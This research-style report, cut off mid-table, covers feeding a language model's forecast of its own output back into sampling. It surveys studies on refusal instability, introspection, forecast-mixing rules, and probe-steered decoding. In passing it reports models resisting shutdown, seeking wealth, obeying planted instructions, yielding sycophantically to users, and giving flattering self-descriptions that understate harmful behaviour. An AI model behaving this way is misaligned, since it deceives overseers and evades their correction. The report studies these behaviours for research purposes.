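# Feeding a model's prediction of its own outputs back into its generation

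## What it means for a model to read its own forecast

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are programs that compute how likely each possible continuation of a text is. A language model, or a small component attached to it, can also predict features of text the model has yet to produce, such as its next few words, the answer it will reach, or whether it will refuse a request. Engineers can only log this prediction, or they can feed it back into the model's generation, so that the output depends partly on a forecast of that output.

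Feeding a model's prediction of its own outputs back into its generation is a family of related techniques and ideas with no founding paper or settled name. No developer appears to have described a deployed chat model that mixes an explicit forecast of its own behaviour into its sampling. The available evidence comes from related work on faster text generation, steering a model's output, machine introspection and self-fulfilling predictions.

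### How a language model writes

A model handles text as tokens, which are chunks of characters, often whole words and sometimes parts of words. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), an introduction for researchers outside the field, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. In Barolo's example, after "The study found that", the model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the rest shared among thousands of other tokens. These probabilities make up the next-token distribution, which is also the base distribution, p, as long as no forecast feeds back into it.

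The program then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, which tends to produce repetitive text. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. Before the draw, the program raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 1 nothing changes, and "participants" stays about 2.7 times as likely as "students". At T = 0.5 that ratio is squared, to about 7.1, and at T = 2 it falls to its square root, about 1.6. Raising the temperature therefore makes text more varied but less predictable and less coherent. Many systems also exclude improbable tokens, keeping either the k most probable (top-k) or the most probable ones that together reach a set share of the probability (top-p).

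The program appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the longer text. This repeats until the model produces an end token or the text reaches a length limit. Each token becomes input for all later ones. For example, a refusal becomes far more likely once a reply has begun with "Sorry".

Ordinary generation already feeds the text a model has written back into the model. This report is about a loop that feeds back the model's prediction of text it has not written yet. Unlike text already written, a prediction can be wrong about the output, and using it can change whether it is wrong. The two loops can overlap. If a model writes "I will probably decline this", those tokens contain a forecast, and ordinary generation feeds them back like any others.

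### A request that the model refuses 30% of the time

Suppose that, at a fixed temperature, a model refuses a borderline request, such as one for a long passage from a copyrighted novel, in 30% of samples and complies in the rest. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found this pattern in real models by giving 876 harmful requests to four models of modest size, 20 times each, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests changed category between runs, for example from a refusal to a partial or full answer. One request for a copyrighted passage got ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the share of requests with inconsistent outcomes across seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Some of that inconsistency is noise from the hardware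 and from the model that labelled the replies, since outcomes varied even with greedy decoding, but that noise does not explain the rise.

The 30% figure is the combined probability of all the complete replies that count as refusals, and it does not appear in the next-token distribution. The direct way to estimate it is to run the model many times and count the refusals, which is slow. Twenty samples leave a standard error of about 10 percentage points on a rate of 30%, and reducing the error to 3 points takes roughly 230. A forecast avoids this sampling by giving one number before the model has answered.

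### Four choices that define a self-forecast

A self-forecast is a prediction of some feature of a model's own later output, either made by the model or read from its internals. The self-model is whatever in the system represents its own states, dispositions or future behaviour, and so produces the forecast. Language models also "predict" tokens all the time, so the two senses need separate terms. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) use "forecasting" for statements about what a model will do and "predicting" for a network's ordinary production of output. Self-forecasts differ in their target, their reach, their source and their relation to the behaviour they describe.

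The target can be a token, a sentence, a behaviour such as refusal, or a trait that shows only across many situations. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, give a definition that covers most of these. They treat the model as a policy π, a rule that assigns probabilities to the next token in any state s, where the state is the text so far. A model is introspective with respect to a function f if it can compute f(π, s) accurately without first writing out its reasoning or its reply. The function f might return the second word of the reply, or the expected value of some property g over the next K tokens. If g is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, and K is long enough to cover the whole reply, that expected value is the chance of a refusal, which is 30% in the example. Forecasting a trait also requires averaging over many prompts. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in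 *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models, among other things, how often they would abandon a correct answer in each subject when the user pushed back.

Forecasting one token ahead is trivial, because the base distribution is already an exact forecast of the next token if the program samples at T = 1 with no cut-offs. Further ahead, a forecast has to allow for tokens that have not been drawn yet. Naphade and colleagues tested short-range forecasts of the k-th word of a reply, for k up to 10, and long-range forecasts of the probability that a model will pick one side of an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it at length. Distance matters more for some targets than for others. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) used sequences from an artificial grammar and found that readouts of the model's internal states clearly beat chance only for the immediate next token, a result it treats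 as inconclusive about planning. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) could often tell from a model's processing of the prompt alone whether it would go on to refuse, though their method did worse when outputs were longer. The two experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but it is plausible that a coarse fact about a reply can be predicted from further ahead than an exact word, such as the 40th.

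A forecast can come from the model's own words, as when someone asks how often it would refuse a request and it writes "30%". It can also come from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict later behaviour from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Ashok and May fitted a linear classifier to the activations at the last token of the prompt, taken from layer 18 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. An extra prediction head is a third possible source. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) describes a shared network trunk with several output heads, each trained to predict a different future token rather than a behaviour such as the refusal rate. Such heads are now common in large models, and Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, lists DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among those that have them.

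The forecaster built by Levy and colleagues is a borderline case of a model predicting itself. It starts with the same weights as the model it predicts and then trains on that model's behaviour. It reads one finished run, including the reasoning, and estimates the chance that a fresh run would reach the same answer. By the end of training it is a separate network, so it is predicting a closely related model more than itself.

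### Unread and closed-loop forecasts

The remaining choice is how the forecast relates to the model's behaviour, and the rest of the subject depends on it. An unread forecast predicts what the model would do if the forecast had no influence on it, while a closed-loop forecast predicts what the model will do under that influence. Because the influence can change what the model does, the same number can be right as an unread forecast and wrong as a closed-loop one.

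Suppose the model in the example forecasts that it will refuse the request 30% of the time, and the forecast is exact. A developer then adds the sentence "You refuse this request 30% of the time" to the prompt. This changes the model's next-token distributions, so the refusal rate may no longer be 30%. The sentence might act as a hint that the request is dubious, for example, and raise the rate to 45%. The forecast is still correct for the original prompt, but it is 15 points too low as a closed-loop forecast, meaning a forecast of what the model does after reading it.

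The function r(f) gives the probability that the model refuses after it is given the forecast f. In the example, r(0.30) = 0.45. Changing the forecast to 45% may not fix the error, because it also changes the input, and r(0.45) might be 0.525. A closed-loop forecast is right only if r(f) = f. A forecast of 60% is badly wrong about the undisturbed model, but it would be right in the closed loop if including "60%" in the prompt led to refusals 60% of the time.

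A forecast can influence the output without the model reading it, because the surrounding software can act on it instead. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such method. High temperatures make models refuse less reliably, so the program first lets the model begin a greedy reply and compares it with a list of typical refusal openings. If the greedy reply is a refusal, the program returns it. If it departs from every known opening, the program discards it and samples a reply at high temperature from the original prompt. A variant often skips the trial run and relies on a readout of activations that estimates the probability of a greedy refusal. Across seven models at T = 2, 98.3% of greedy refusals survived with the gate, compared with 91.9% without it.

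An error-free gate like this changes the refusal rate for the 30% request only if the greedy reply is a refusal. The user then gets that refusal every time, so the rate rises from 30% to 100%. If the greedy reply is an answer, the program samples as before and the rate stays at 30%. The forecast that drives the gate is correct in both cases, because the greedy reply does not depend on how the gate uses the forecast. A forecast of the reply the user receives would have to take the gate into account.

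Extra prediction heads are mainly used to speed up generation, and it takes an explicit check to keep their forecasts from changing the output distribution. The heads draft several tokens according to their own probabilities q, and the full model then scores the whole draft in one pass, giving probabilities p. The program accepts each drafted token x with probability p(x)/q(x), or always if that ratio exceeds 1. At the first rejection, it draws a replacement from the part of p that exceeds q. Acceptance contributes the smaller of p(x) and q(x) to the probability of emitting x, and replacement contributes any excess of p(x) over q(x), so the total is exactly p(x). The text therefore follows the full model's distribution however poor the forecast is. *Pair-In, Pair-Out* (2026) warns that without such a check, unreliable drafts get into the text and hurt accuracy.

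Anand, Parwani and Cao (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Token Prediction*, show that even with the check in place, looking at the forecast at the wrong moment can bias the output. Suppose the text is a series of fair coin flips, 0 or 1, and the prediction heads have exactly the right probabilities, so every drafted token passes. The heads draft two flips. If the second is a 1, the program keeps both; otherwise it keeps only the first, and the model draws the second again. The drafted second flip is 1 half the time, and when it isn't, the new draw gives 1 with probability 1/2. The second flip therefore ends up as 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, instead of the 1/2 an untouched model would give. Although the forecast was accurate, letting its content decide whether to keep it caused the bias. Anand and colleagues avoid this by fixing the length of the draft before generating it.

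Training a model to describe its own behaviour can also change that behaviour, though more slowly than putting a prediction in its prompt. Blandfort and Pawar's main experiments assume that asking a model about its behaviour does not alter it, which is reasonable when the question and the test take place in separate conversations. But when they fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour to improve their self-descriptions, the behaviour changed too. On a measure of how readily the models agree, the shift ranged from 0.042 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 0.269 for Llama-3.3-70B, and the retrained Llama's self-descriptions partly matched its behaviour before the training. This effect came through the models' weights, not their sampling, so it is little evidence of how much a sentence in a prompt would change behaviour.

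### Three questions

What the forecast can change depends on how the developer feeds it into generation. The developer can write it into the prompt, use it to adjust the token probabilities with some mixing weight, pass it to the network as a vector, or use it to choose between decoding procedures, as the refusal gate does.

A model's forecast can be accurate without affecting what the model does. A display that puts the chance of refusal at 30% may track refusals closely only because the display and the refusals depend on the same activations. In that case, someone could change the number to 70% and the model would refuse as often as before, so the self-model only monitors behavior. If changing the number changes the refusal rate, the self-model is causal, and its accuracy can no longer be judged separately from its influence.

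In the example, the forecast was fed in once and changed the refusal rate by 15 points. A system could instead issue a new forecast after every token or every turn of a conversation, each based on behaviour that earlier forecasts had already altered. The refusal rate might then return to its original level, settle at a new one, or keep shifting until the model always or never refuses.

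## How well models forecast their own output

If a display gives a 30% chance of refusal but the model refuses 60% of the time, feeding that number back into generation adds an error. Most accuracy tests use forecasts expressed in words. Researchers ask for the forecast in one conversation and observe the behaviour in another, so the forecast is not in the model's context when it produces the behaviour.

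Many of the tests also compare a model's forecasts of its own output with another model's forecasts of that output. A developer who wants to use a forecast mainly needs it to be accurate, and the comparison shows whether a separate model could provide one that is just as good.

### Training a model to predict itself

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked a model to predict a property of its output for a given prompt. For a prompt such as the start of a Wikipedia sentence, they asked what the second character of the output would be. For other prompts, they asked whether the output would be an even number, or whether it would favour the more wealth-seeking of two options. They asked for a property rather than the whole output because a model could produce the whole output by ignoring the words "suppose you were asked" and responding to the prompt. The model had to make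 its prediction without written reasoning. The researchers then ran the prompt separately, at temperature 0, to check the prediction.

Before this training, the models predicted properties of their own answers about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained each model further on 30,000 examples, each pairing a hypothetical question with a property of the model's real answer. They trained on six datasets and tested on six others, asking about the same properties in both. For example, a model that had learned to predict the second character of its continuation of a Wikipedia passage might be tested on the second character of the next animal it would add to a list. The accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

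That rise could come entirely from the examples, which might teach any capable model how GPT-4o tends to answer. To control for this, the researchers trained a second model on the same record of answers. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, about 17 points more often than GPT-4o, which reached 31.8% after training on Llama's answers. GPT-4o was the more capable model overall, so general ability does not explain its lower score. GPT-4o also predicted its own answers better than Llama did, at 49.4% compared with 36.6%. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples.

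Training also improved the models' forecasts of probabilities, which the refusal display needs. Binder and colleagues sampled answers and forecasts 20 times per prompt at temperature 1 and compared the two distributions. For the second character of Llama's animal names, the mean absolute deviation between them fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training on Llama's own answers, compared with 21.3 after training on another model's answers. The training examples contained only temperature-0 answers, so they didn't show how likely the alternatives were. Llama improved less on other properties.

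For longer outputs, the models' forecasts were no better than always guessing the most common answer. This was true when they were asked for the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their story, or the length of their response. Binder and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that a model forecasts by self-simulation, meaning that it computes its answer internally and then extracts the property from it. One pass through the network may be enough to do this for a short answer but not for a whole review.

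In one case, a model forecast its own behavior well, but no better than another model did. The trained Llama predicted whether it would switch its answer when a user said "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, against a baseline of 50%. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's record, predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5% accuracy.

### Untrained models and their peers

Naphade and colleagues found a self-advantage without any fine-tuning. Two of their four tasks, already described, are forecasting the k-th word of a reply and forecasting choices in ethical dilemmas. On the k-th word, Llama 3.3 70B did best with 60.4%, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 42.6% and Hermes 4 405B 38.2%. The main text allows k up to 10, but the appendix lists only 1 to 3, so the scores may cover just the first three words. In the other two tasks, the model infers an input from an output. One asks it to pick which of several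 paraphrased prompts produced a given answer. The other asks it to guess a secret word from ten clues that another copy of itself wrote. All ten models scored above 90% on the secret-word task, so it hardly distinguishes them.

Across the tasks, models predicted their own outputs better than their peers did (p = 0.021). The control is weaker than Binder's, however, because the peers were not given a record of the target's past outputs. A model has some almost automatic advantage in predicting the first word of its answer, because it can begin to answer and the word it produces is likely to be right. A peer that does the same produces the first word of its own answer, which is a poor guide to the target's because Naphade and colleagues chose tasks on which the models' answers differ.

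One of their own experiments fits this reading. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 questions with arbitrary words. The model could then predict the first or second word of its reply, although its training included no questions asking for such predictions. It apparently used the same learned link between a question and a word both to answer and to predict its answer.

The dilemma task is a better test of foresight, because the model has to predict the choice it will reach after long reasoning. GPT 5.2 came closer to its reasoned choices when asked to predict them than when asked for an immediate decision. However, the measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes confident errors heavily, so the prediction prompt could have improved the score merely by making the model's probabilities less extreme.

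### Forecasting rates across many situations

Blandfort and Pawar asked models to forecast how often they would show a behaviour across many situations, rather than a property of one answer. Their nine evaluations cover behaviours such as bias, lying under pressure and exploiting flaws in a test. Each evaluation is split into conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The model forecasts the rate for every condition, and its score is the correlation r between the forecast and measured rates, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relation. They tested nine models from six labs, and ran three of the models both with and without reasoning.

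| What the forecaster received | The model, about itself | The model, about AI agents in general | Another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (average of other models' self-reports) |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | – | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4, given the same rates) |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (average of other models' answers about themselves) |

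Direct self-report was almost useless. Showing the model the test items helped, but it helped just as much when the question was about "capable AI agents in general" as when it was about the model itself. The 0.35 for the other models is somewhat inflated, since averaging several forecasts cancels some of their errors. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers, which had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of others. The best predictor in the study, at 0.53, was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which doesn't require asking the target model anything.

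Low scores would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would be no model-specific behaviour to predict. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of a model's reliable variation that is specific to that model as 1 − (r_pool/c)², where r_pool is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share was only about 0.04 for accuracy on exam subjects, but about 0.97 on tests of whether agents follow policies. The agent tests were weaker in another way, because the model was given only the opening of a long interaction and had to predict the rest. Forecasts based on the items added a little to what the other models' behaviour already predicted (a partial correlation of 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.20), but a model could achieve that by interpreting the items well,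 without using any information about itself.

Correlation also doesn't measure whether forecasts are too high or too low overall. A model whose forecasts are always 20 points too low can have a perfect correlation of 1, but a refusal display built on those forecasts would be wrong every time. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, answers about "you" were 0.15 lower than answers about agents in general. In a check that changed only the subject of the question, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, against 49% with the other subject. Models seem to answer "would you" with a statement of policy ("I would not") when the researchers wanted a frequency. If the bias favours whatever looks good, a model that refuses a harmful request 30% of the time may well forecast a much higher rate, although this is an extrapolation.

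Larger models did not clearly do better. On the four evaluations that allow a comparison, self-reports from Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.02 higher than those of smaller models. The interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) describes a similar default in models with implanted behaviours, which tend to call themselves helpful and harmless unless extra training teaches them to report what they have learned.

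### Privileged access

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a model introspects only if its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation. They support this strict definition with cases like a person reading their own temperature from a thermometer, which anyone else in the room could also do.

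One study tested whether models can judge their own sampling temperature. Four GPT and Gemini models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. Models judged their own sentences no more accurately than other models did, and neither beat chance. This is weak evidence about how well models forecast their words, because the network never receives the temperature setting. That limitation matters more for forecasting rates. If a model's refusal rate depends on temperature, the model cannot adjust its forecast unless someone tells it the temperature.

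Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that some apparent self-knowledge comes from the input. They re-examined experiments in which a model sees example sentences with labels that researchers computed from the model's own activations, then labels new sentences. Simple classifiers matched or beat the model when given only the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the words before the network processes them. When Singh and colleagues scrambled the labels used to define the activation pattern, so that it no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the larger class.

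Singh and colleagues also require a second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from an internal state that represents another internal state. In their view, Binder's result shows privileged access but does not meet this requirement, because a model could simulate its answer and read off the second character. The objection does not matter to a developer who only wants a forecast, since a simulated answer still gives a correct one.

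A closed-loop forecast also requires knowing how a change to the prompt will change the output. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar ability by editing prompts, counting how often a behaviour occurred before and after, and testing whether models could predict the change. Gemma-3-27B misdescribed what a piece of code does in 26 of 30 replies when the code named its parameters "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when it named them "a" and "b". Models trained on such results became much better at predicting whether an edit would change their behaviour, even on prompts from a source not used in training. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on each other's results as well as their own, each forecast the other as well as it forecast itself. Adding "You refuse this request 30% of the time" is also an edit to the prompt,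 so an outside model might predict its effect just as well, but the study did not test that kind of edit.

### Where the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between forecasting a single answer and forecasting a rate over many situations. Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's training on four newer models and improved their forecasts of single answers. Llama 3.3 70B went from 45.8% to 73.6% on properties of single answers, and Qwen3-30B from 34.2% to 70.2%. The same models hardly improved at forecasting rates. Llama's self-report correlation moved from 0.18 to 0.19, and Qwen's from 0.13 to 0.20. A model can therefore learn to forecast single answers without learning how it tends to behave.

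Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that the cause is what the network's activations contain. While the network processes a prompt, they already contain information about the coming answer, and training only has to connect that information to a report. No single pass contains the model's average behaviour over hundreds of prompts. The refusal rate in the running example lies between these cases, since it concerns one prompt but many possible replies. Probes that predict refusals from activations suggest that the network holds some of the relevant information, and Binder's calibration results suggest that training could teach a model to state it. Neither directly tests whether a model can correctly report a refusal rate of 30%.

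Self-advantage also depends on how much models differ. Models complete sentences differently, but many give in to a doubtful user in similar circumstances, which would explain why GPT-4o could predict Llama's sycophancy. Similarity between models can't be the full explanation, because Blandfort and Pawar found no reliable self-advantage even on behaviours that vary strongly between models. Their results are evidence against the broad claim that models know their own dispositions, but they don't contradict the narrower findings about words and short answers.

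How well models forecast their own output without being trained to do so is less clear. Binder's models barely beat a simple guess before training, whereas Naphade's named the right word about half the time. Naphade's task took one step fewer, since the models had to name a word rather than find its second character. Naphade's models were also mostly newer, and they were compared with other models rather than with a guess of the most common word. Any of these could explain the difference.

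### Training on its own record changes the model

Since training improves forecasts of single answers, a developer might also try to train a model to forecast how often it gives a particular answer. Blandfort and Pawar tried this in the fine-tuning mentioned earlier, which also changed the behaviour of all four models. They chose the acquiescence gap, which differs between models and measures how much more often a model affirms something about itself when the affirming answer is "yes" than when it is "no". Each training prompt showed several example questions and asked how many of 100 similar ones the model would answer with "Yes", and the correct reply was the model's own measured figure. They then tested the models' forecasts of the gap on 40 categories of questions held out of training. The table uses the paper's column headings.

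| Model | Forecast against behaviour, before training | Forecast against new behaviour, after training | Forecast against old behaviour, after training | Shift in the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.117 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.051 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.042 |

All four forecasts improved. The behaviour probably shifted because the same weights produce both the forecasts and the behaviour, so training the model to write "83" can also change how it answers the questions, which leaves the training record out of date.

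Llama's two figures after training may be swapped. Blandfort and Pawar write that accuracy against the old record overstates self-knowledge. Qwen's figures fit that statement, but Llama's, as labelled, show a better match with the new behaviour than with the old record. Whether or not Llama's figures are swapped, the gap between the two correlations grows with the shift: about 0.01 for DeepSeek and Gemma, 0.10 for Qwen and 0.20 for Llama. This pattern is worth checking, but four models are too few to establish it.

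Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. The forecasts are right only if the model's behaviour after training matches the record used for training, just as a forecast in the prompt is right only if r(f) = f. One could measure the retrained model's behaviour, train again on the new record, and repeat until the behaviour stops changing. They ran only one round, which was almost enough for Gemma. It is unknown whether Llama's behaviour would stop changing after several.

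Training can also make a model's behaviour easier to predict without its self-reports. On an evaluation of demographic bias, the correlation for Llama's self-report rose by 0.22, but the correlation for a forecast based only on other models' average behaviour also rose, by 0.13. More than half of the apparent gain in self-knowledge may therefore reflect Llama's behaviour becoming more typical. After subtracting the forecast's gain from the self-report's gain, improvements of 0.07 to 0.29 remained across the four models. The training brought no consistent gain on sycophancy or exam accuracy.

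Binder and colleagues had noticed a small shift of this kind in 2024. They trained the second model on the retrained Llama's answers rather than the original's, so both forecasters had the same target. They also matched the variety of answers before and after training, and Llama still predicted itself better than the second model did. Their comparison is therefore valid, but the 48.5% is Llama's accuracy in predicting its behaviour after retraining. A developer who trains a model to forecast itself would also have to measure its behaviour again before trusting the forecasts.

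## Ways to mix a forecast into sampling

Suppose a model is about to answer the borderline request from earlier, and its reply can begin with only three words: "I", "The" or "Here". The base distribution over these words is p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). A forecast from some other source, such as an extra prediction head, gives q = (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). The program can output only one word, so the developer needs a rule for combining p and q.

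### Averaging and multiplying

Arithmetic mixing takes a weighted average, (1−λ)p + λq, where the mixing weight λ runs from 0 (model only) to 1 (forecast only). At λ = 0.5, "I" gets (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.70, and the full result is (0.70, 0.225, 0.075). Flipping a fair coin before each word, then drawing from p on heads and from q on tails, gives the same probabilities.

Geometric mixing averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The program computes p^(1−λ) × q^λ for each word and rescales the results to sum to one. At λ = 0.5 the three products are 0.693, 0.212 and 0.071. They add up to 0.976, so rescaling gives about (0.71, 0.217, 0.072).

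The two rules nearly agree here because p and q are similar. They diverge when the forecast gives a word zero probability. If q were (0.8, 0.2, 0), arithmetic mixing would still give "Here" a probability of 0.05, whereas geometric mixing would give it zero at any λ above 0, so a mistaken zero in the forecast can remove a word that the model would have used.

*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes arithmetic mixing, under the name "weighted ensembling", and contrastive decoding, which works in the opposite direction. Contrastive decoding divides p by q^λ, which lowers the probability of words that q favours. With a self-forecast as q, it would push the model away from whatever the forecast predicted. The table applies these rules to the example, and adds a fourth that multiplies p by the forecast without reducing p's own weight.

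| Rule | Formula, before any rescaling | "I" | "The" | "Here" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | p | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Arithmetic mixing, λ = 0.5 | (1−λ)p + λq | 0.700 | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| Geometric mixing, λ = 0.5 | p^(1−λ) × q^λ | 0.710 | 0.217 | 0.072 |
| Multiplying on top, β = 1 | p × q^β | 0.906 | 0.085 | 0.009 |
| Contrastive decoding, λ = 0.5 | p / q^λ | 0.354 | 0.409 | 0.236 |

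### A perfect forecast of the next word changes nothing

If the forecast q exactly matches the model's next-token distribution p, mixing them leaves the output distribution unchanged for any weight λ. Arithmetic mixing gives (1−λ)p + λp = p, and geometric mixing gives p^(1−λ) × p^λ = p.

Multiplying the model's probabilities p by an identical forecast raised to the power β changes the distribution, but only in the way the existing temperature setting does. The product p × p^β equals p^(1+β), and sampling at temperature T raises probabilities to the power 1/T, so the result is ordinary sampling at T = 1/(1+β). With β = 1, the temperature is 0.5, and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes about (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) after normalization.

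A forecast can therefore add something new only if it covers more than the next token, uses information that the base distribution lacks, or is wrong. This makes some of the accuracy results above less useful than they seem. Models forecast the first words of their replies fairly well, but the sampler already has the distribution of the first word, so the forecasts worth mixing in are those about later behaviour.

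### Weighting each word by what it leads to

The model in the example refuses the request 30% of the time. Suppose 40% of replies beginning with "I" end in a refusal, as do 15% of replies beginning with either of the other words. These figures match the overall rate, since 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.30.

A developer who wants more refusals can multiply each word's probability by the chance of refusal after it. The products are 0.24, 0.045 and 0.015, and dividing them by their sum, 0.30, gives (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), the forecast q from the start of the section. By Bayes' rule, q is the distribution of the first word among replies that end in a refusal. It is wrong as a prediction of the next word in general.

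Reweighting only the first word raises the refusal rate to just 35%, but reweighting every word with exact predictions raises it to 100%. At each step, the program multiplies the word's probability by the chance of refusal after the word and divides by the chance before it. Over a whole reply, the intermediate chances cancel. Each refusal ends up with its original probability divided by 0.30, the chance of refusal before the first word, and every other reply gets probability zero. Refusals therefore keep their proportions relative to each other. The predictions are unread forecasts, because they describe how the model would continue if the program stopped steering.

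Looking ahead doesn't change the output probabilities if the developer has no preference between outcomes. Suppose the program first draws an outcome at the forecast rates, 30% refusal and 70% compliance, and then steers exactly towards it. When it draws compliance, the probabilities for the first word are (0.514, 0.364, 0.121). Averaging the refusal and compliance cases with weights of 30% and 70% gives the base distribution, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). If the forecast wrongly put refusal at 45%, the program would refuse 45% of the time instead of 30%.

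*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) introduced a practical version of this reweighting. It trains a small classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have some attribute, such as formality. Every prefix of a labelled text becomes a training example with the full text's label. During generation, FUDGE multiplies the language model's next-token probabilities by the classifier's predictions and rescales the results. To save time, it considers only the 200 most probable next tokens.

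In one test, Yang and Klein had GPT2-Medium, an early language model, complete the final couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The second line had to scan as iambic pentameter, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. They trained one predictor for each requirement on 10 million texts that GPT2-Medium had generated, and multiplied the three predictions together. A rule-based checker passed 44% of the resulting lines, compared with 21% from a version of the model fine-tuned for the task and none from the unaided model. The checker was narrow and passed only 45% of Shakespeare's own lines.

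In one line, the program looked ahead to place a rhyme for "fear" on the tenth syllable. After seven syllables, it wrote "pretty clear" rather than "clear", which would have ended the line too early. But the control made the text less fluent. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose from 44.3 to 70.9. The method can also fail, because the predictions are approximate and the program considers only 200 tokens.

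### Future Probe Controlled Generation

FUDGE's predictors are separate networks that read text. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) introduced Future Probe Controlled Generation, which takes the forecast from the model's own activations and uses it to choose whole sentences. They tested it on six behaviours in four open models that write out their reasoning before answering. Three of the behaviours came from two-option questions: taking a smaller reward now over a larger one later, seeking wealth, and resisting shutdown. The other three were complying with harmful requests, obeying an instruction planted in the user's text, and siding with users who were in the wrong.

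Training the probes required labels for unfinished replies. The researchers sampled ten replies to each prompt and split them into sentences. After every sentence, they sampled at least ten completions and used the share that showed the behaviour as the label. For one harmful request, where the behaviour was complying, the label was 70% after an opening that began "Okay, so I need to" and 40% after one that began "Alright, so I need to". The labels are noisy, since ten completions leave a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. Depending on the model and dataset, 23% to 88% of prompts led to the behaviour in some replies but not others, so the probes had plenty of variation to predict.

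The probes were linear classifiers that read the activations of a single layer at the end of each sentence. Kortukov and colleagues trained them on 100 prompts per dataset and tested them on 100 others. Across 24 combinations of model and dataset, the probes correctly predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not in 64% to 91% of cases, and their accuracy exceeded 70% in 20 of the combinations. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when a behaviour is rare. For example, gpt-oss-20b chose the wealth-seeking option in only 7.7% of test runs, so always answering "no" would usually be right. The average error of the predicted probabilities is a better guide. It was typically 10 to 20 percentage points on the three open-ended behaviours and 20 to 30 on the two-option questions, and it was always lower than the error from guessing the dataset's average.

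Kortukov and colleagues also argue that models represent an upcoming behaviour differently from one already present in the text. They trained a second set of probes only on activations from final answers, where the behaviour has already happened. These "detection" probes were much worse than the first set at predicting the outcome from the reasoning, though the gap narrowed towards the end and vanished in the final answer. The result doesn't prove that the model has two separate representations, because a probe trained only on answers might fail on reasoning just because the two kinds of text differ. Either way, a probe that recognizes refusals in finished answers may be poor at forecasting them.

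To steer a reply, the program samples ten candidates for the next sentence, runs each through the model, and uses a probe on the activations to predict the chance of the behaviour. It keeps the candidate with the highest predicted chance, or the lowest if the aim is to prevent the behaviour, then repeats the process for the next sentence. For this step the researchers used small neural networks as probes, which were slightly more accurate than the linear ones. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of replies that showed the behaviour when the program steered against it, did not steer, and steered towards it.

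| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-14B | gpt-oss-20b | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
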